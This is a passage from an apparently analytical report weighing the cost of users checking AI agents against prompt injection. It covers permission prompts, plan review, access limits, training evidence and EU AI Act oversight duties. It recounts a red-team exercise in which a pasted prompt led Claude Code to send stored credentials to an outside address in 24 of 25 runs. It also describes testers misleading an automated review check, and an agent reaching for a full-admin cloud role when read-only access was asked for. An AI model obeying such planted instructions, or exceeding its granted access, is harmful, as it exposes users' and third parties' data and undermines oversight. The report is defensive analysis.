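| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figure for Claude Code's original requests rose from 54 to 67 per cent on the second run because the check doesn't always give the same result. Stating the limits made a much larger difference. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

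This is the best evidence so far that one of the five tasks, giving narrow instructions, is worth teaching. But Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, whereas real users would have to think of them. The study's prompt injection tasks also produced no out-of-scope actions, so it shows that clear limits prevent misunderstandings but doesn't show that they stop attackers.

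Anthropic still advises human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, even with the check on. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

### When the attacker deceives the user

An attacker can also get the user to give the agent harmful instructions. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to send stored login credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

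Anthropic says its model-level defences couldn't have helped, because they check actions against what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. In its August account, Anthropic says the newer check should never approve sending secrets outside, even on request, but doesn't report testing it against the February prompt. When the instruction comes from the user, Anthropic trusts limits on the agent's environment that block the outgoing connection or keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

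Phishing research applies almost directly to this case, because the person being deceived is the user. In *PromptFix*, Rebholz compares the exercise to ClickFix, a scam that persuades people to copy a malicious command and run it on their own computer. Training would plausibly have helped a little, because the harmful step was in plain text that the employee could have read. A course can teach a simple rule: people should read any prompt they are sent before running it, and confirm unusual requests with the sender through another channel. Students who took the German phishing course retained a simple rule for five months.

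The effect would probably be small, though. At UC San Diego Health, embedded training made almost no difference to how often employees fell for the most tempting lure. An ordinary favour for a colleague is also a tempting lure, and an employee of an AI company had probably already heard of prompt injection. Anthropic doesn't say how many employees the researcher approached, so their failure rate is unknown. The 24 successes out of 25 measure only how reliably the agent obeyed.

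The exercise also led to a mistake that training on how to report attacks could cover. Someone posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Employees who report an injection by forwarding its text could expose their colleagues' agents in the same way.

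In other cases, training could not have protected the user. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several flaws in Claude Code, three of which let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review it, and a settings file inside ran the attacker's code while Claude Code was starting up, before the developer saw the prompt asking whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer.

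All of these cases come from exercises and researchers' reports. In a March submission to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) said it based its description of threats to agents on its own research and testing, not on observed incidents. It also said that most attackers still made more money from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents, but it expected that to change as companies gave agents access to more valuable data.

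## How much checking a user can do

Checking an agent takes time, and people at work already have passwords to update, simulated phishing emails to avoid and yearly courses to finish. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the burden a rule placed on them personally against what they and the company would gain from it. The researchers call the effort people will put into such rules a compliance budget, and advise companies to manage it like a financial budget because it can limit what any security measure achieves.

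In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse adds that the burden employees perceive matters more than the measurable burden, and that it accumulates across tasks. Her examples include half an hour a day spent logging in. Some employees find workarounds, such as gadgets that jiggle the mouse to keep the screen from locking. A user who switches off an agent's permission prompts is doing much the same thing.

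Seventeen interviews can't show how big the budget is, and it probably varies between people and jobs. But if it exists at all, reading every prompt, as a course might ask, uses effort that users also need for their other security chores.

### When ignoring advice makes sense

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. Suppose a fraction p of users suffers a harm H each year, and a piece of advice lowers that fraction by Δp. Following the advice is worthwhile only if

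yearly cost of following it, per user < Δp × H

In one of his examples, an attack affects 1 per cent of users a year, and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so even advice that prevented every attack would have to take each user less than one second a day to save time overall.

Herley, a Microsoft researcher, estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. If all of them spent a minute a day checking web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage. He accepts that most security advice lowers risk, but objects that the people who give it treat users' time as free.

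A manipulated agent may harm people other than its user. An agent that forwards an inbox leaks private details about everyone who wrote to it, and one with access to company files can expose an employer's clients. A user who considers only the harm to themselves will therefore check too little, so the fact that users skip a check doesn't prove that it isn't worth doing.

It is a weaker reply to Herley's overall calculation, which compares all users' time with total losses, including those that banks absorb. Counting the losses of employers and third parties makes H larger. Whether H becomes large enough depends on how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do, and there is little public data on either.

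Agent users may also have less protection than bank customers. Herley notes that American rules limit a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they report it within two days, even if they were careless. A payment might not count as unauthorised if the customer had let an agent shop for them, and Anthropic's terms hold users responsible for purchases Claude makes.

Herley also treats the rate of attacks as fixed. If everyone stopped checking, more attacks would succeed and attackers would have more reason to try them. Current losses are therefore an imperfect measure of the value of checking.

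### A hundred prompts a day

Anthropic says that permission prompts present developers with "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day, but it doesn't say how long each one takes. Ten seconds might be enough to read the recipient and the attachment of an email, while understanding a short script probably takes at least a minute. The table shows the total reading time under each assumption.

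| Prompts per day | At 10 seconds each | At 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 300 | 50 minutes | 5 hours |

Over 250 working days, 100 prompts a day would take about 69 hours at 10 seconds per prompt and 417 hours at one minute per prompt. These figures leave out the time people need to get back to what they were doing, which Sasse counts as part of the burden of security tasks.

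Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted its automated action check submit about 25 per cent more code changes. This gives some idea of how much interruptions slow work, but customers who adopted the check may differ from those who didn't, and more code changes don't necessarily mean more useful work.

Herley's rule can be used to estimate roughly whether the reading is worthwhile. Suppose again that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, so a user with 100 prompts a day meets about 2.5 attacks a year. Suppose also that reading each prompt for ten seconds stops two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, which is far better than Anthropic's testers managed. The 69 hours of reading would then prevent about 1.7 attacks a year, or one for every 42 hours of reading.

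On these assumptions, reading prompts is worthwhile if an average successful attack does more than 42 hours' worth of damage. Leaking a client database would easily do that much damage, but adding ten dollars to a taxi fare would not. If reading each prompt takes a minute, the threshold rises to 250 hours. It also rises tenfold if attacks are ten times rarer. This calculation understates the value of reading prompts, because reading also catches the agent's ordinary mistakes.

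Having software decide most cases reduces checking time much more than reading faster does. A 200-fold reduction in prompts, like the one in Codex, would leave our user with one every two days. Spending a full minute on each would take about two hours a year, and a larger share of them would be worth reading.

### What training might add

The German state office's tutorial took a total of 6,600 to 8,800 working hours. Repeating it every four months, often enough to keep at least half the gain, would take each person 9 to 12 hours a year. Companies also pay for the courses and the staff who run them. Ho and colleagues call the expense of phishing training "considerable" and cite earlier studies in which the training also caused stress and security fatigue.

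Even so, 9 to 12 hours of lessons is much less than the 69 hours a year that reading would take if people did what the course taught them. An employer who plans only for the lesson time will leave out the larger amount of time that employees would then spend checking prompts.

The gain is harder to estimate because nobody has tested such a course. The following figures are only illustrative. They apply effects from the San Diego phishing trial to the results of the testers who caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

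| Assumed effect of training | Dangerous commands missed |
|---|---|
| None | 86.4% |
| 1.7 percentage points fewer missed | 84.7% |
| 19% lower odds of missing one | 83.7% |
| 19% fewer missed | 70.0% |

The last two rows differ because odds and rates are different measures. The odds of missing a command are the number missed divided by the number caught, here 86.4 to 13.6. When most people fail, a 19 per cent cut in the odds barely changes the failure rate. The San Diego estimate was for odds, so the 70 per cent figure overstates the benefit of training. It may also overstate the benefit because the 19 per cent came from employees who chose to finish a lesson.

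Training could do better than any of these rows, because the testers had no previous training. But it would have to cut misses by 87 per cent to match the automated check, which missed 11 per cent of the same commands.

For the user who meets 2.5 attacks a year, a gain of 1.7 points would stop one extra attack about every 24 years, and a fall to 70 per cent would stop one about every two and a half years. If lessons took ten hours a year, stopping one attack would take about 235 hours of lessons in the first case and 24 in the second. Neither figure includes extra time spent reading prompts.

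### Which of the five tasks are worth the time

The five tasks that companies give users differ greatly in how much work they require and in whether the user has to notice the attack.

| Task | How often | Time needed | Does the user have to notice the attack? | Evidence on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting access | At set-up, then when the work changes | Minutes | No | Untested, but simple phishing rules lasted five months |
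| Giving narrow instructions | Every task | A sentence or two | No | Clear limits help, but nobody tested teaching people to write them |
| Watching the agent | Throughout the task | As long as the task | Yes | No trial, and attention declines over long watches |
| Reviewing requests | Up to hundreds a day | Seconds to minutes each | Yes | No trial with agents, and small or no gains in phishing |
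| Reporting | After something odd happens | A few minutes | Its effects, at least | No significant gain in the fintech trial |

Limiting access is the best use of a user's time. Twenty minutes at set-up and ten minutes every three months would total less than an hour in the first year. For an email agent, the Frontier Model Forum suggests letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, access only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Any of these could stop an agent from forwarding private messages to a stranger.

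However, people don't always set limits well, as the study of permission policies and Claude Code's usage records showed. A bad rule also keeps doing harm until someone changes it, whereas a wrongly approved prompt usually affects one action. Ready-made limits that users can loosen for a particular job would depend less on users' judgement. Some agents already let people grant one-time access to sensitive information.

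Narrow instructions take almost as little effort, and adding a single sentence made a large difference in tests by Yang and colleagues. A course could give people a short template with, for example, spaces to name the files the agent may change and the people it may contact. This would more clearly reduce misunderstandings than attacks.

Reviewing a plan falls between setting limits and answering prompts. Someone who gives an agent five jobs a day and reads each plan for two minutes spends ten minutes a day on review. People reject 39 per cent of plans, so evidently many users do read them. Reviewing plans is therefore a good way to catch a step that goes beyond the request, but a plan can't reveal an instruction that the agent hasn't encountered yet.

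Watching an agent work is the least realistic task. Watching a two-hour run takes two hours, so the user saves little time by handing the work over. Several agents are even harder to watch, because four agents running at once for two hours produce eight hours of activity. The Frontier Model Forum calls checking every output "impractical" when agents work in parallel and influence one another.

Individual approvals are worth a user's time when they are rare and the stakes are high. A user can reasonably spend two minutes checking a bank transfer or a deletion they can't undo. Checking a hundred file edits at two minutes each would take more than three hours, and a user who tried would probably soon stop.

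Users seldom need to report anything, so reporting takes up little of the time they have for checking. A course needs only a few minutes to teach them where the report button is and what to report.

### Who is doing the checking

Ordinary consumers have no security team or employer to choose safe settings for them. They may use an agent for a few errands a week, so reading time is less of a problem for them than for a developer. But nobody can require them to take a course. Consumers need safe defaults more than any other group does, and they need prompts about things they can judge.

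Office staff can often judge an agent's work better than its commands. Someone in accounts may notice that a payment is going to an unfamiliar supplier but not know what a line of Python would do. Their employer can also choose settings for everyone. According to Anthropic, the health company Garner Health used central settings to make the automated check the default for all 550 of its employees. This takes an administrator some time but requires nothing from other staff.

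Developers can read the commands, but recognising some of the dangerous ones takes specialised knowledge. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked this. A developer would have needed to know the role names to spot the mismatch, because the command otherwise looked like a plausible request about billing. No attacker was involved, but one could exploit the same gap in knowledge.

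A dedicated reviewer doesn't have to fit checking around other work, and the employer can give them breaks, plant test attacks and measure how many they catch. But the work is expensive. A reviewer who spends a minute on each prompt can read 360 in a six-hour day, fewer than four users produce at 100 a day each. If software reduced the number needing review to one per user every two days, the same reviewer could cover 720 users.

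A reviewer may also lack the information needed to decide. The user knows whether they meant to send a contract to an outside lawyer, but a reviewer on the security team would have to ask. Even dedicated staff miss targets that rarely appear.

### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has rules on teaching people about AI that apply to organisations in general. Its rules on human oversight cover only systems that it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in employment, education and law enforcement. An agent sold for screening job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that sorts a user's inbox usually wouldn't be.

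Lawmakers weakened the teaching requirement in 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the old and new versions of Article 4 side by side. The old version required organisations that supply AI systems or use them professionally to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

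The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains that strict duties didn't suit every organisation and were a particular burden on smaller ones. The law defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to make informed use of AI and be aware of its risks and possible harms. An employer could plausibly meet the duty with a short course on what agents do and how attackers redirect them. Article 4 doesn't require the employer to check whether anyone catches more attacks afterwards.

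This duty doesn't depend on training making people good at detecting manipulation, so the evidence doesn't contradict it. But the duty gives little assurance of protection. People who use an agent purely for personal purposes have no duties under the Act, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, and nobody has to train them.

The oversight rules are more demanding. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign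 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These oversight rules are in the Act but don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those in products such as medical devices.

A company can give an overseer the authority to override an agent and a working stop button, but detecting anomalies depends on what the overseer notices. Most participants in HAT-Lab missed the manipulation even when an alert appeared, and nobody has shown which training would give an overseer the "necessary competence" to do better. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since complacency affects experts too, and the developers who knew of incidents with agents were no more careful than the rest.

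Under Article 14, companies can build oversight measures into the product, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the overseer's vigilance. A separate article requires high-risk systems themselves to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier say in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias asymmetrically between the companies that supply a system and the organisations that use it. Both have some control over the problem, since the supplier designs the prompts and the organisation decides how many one person has to answer.

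The law requires much more checking for matches from remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before an organisation acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. This is practical for an occasional match, but requiring it for 100 prompts a day would double a workload that one person already can't manage.
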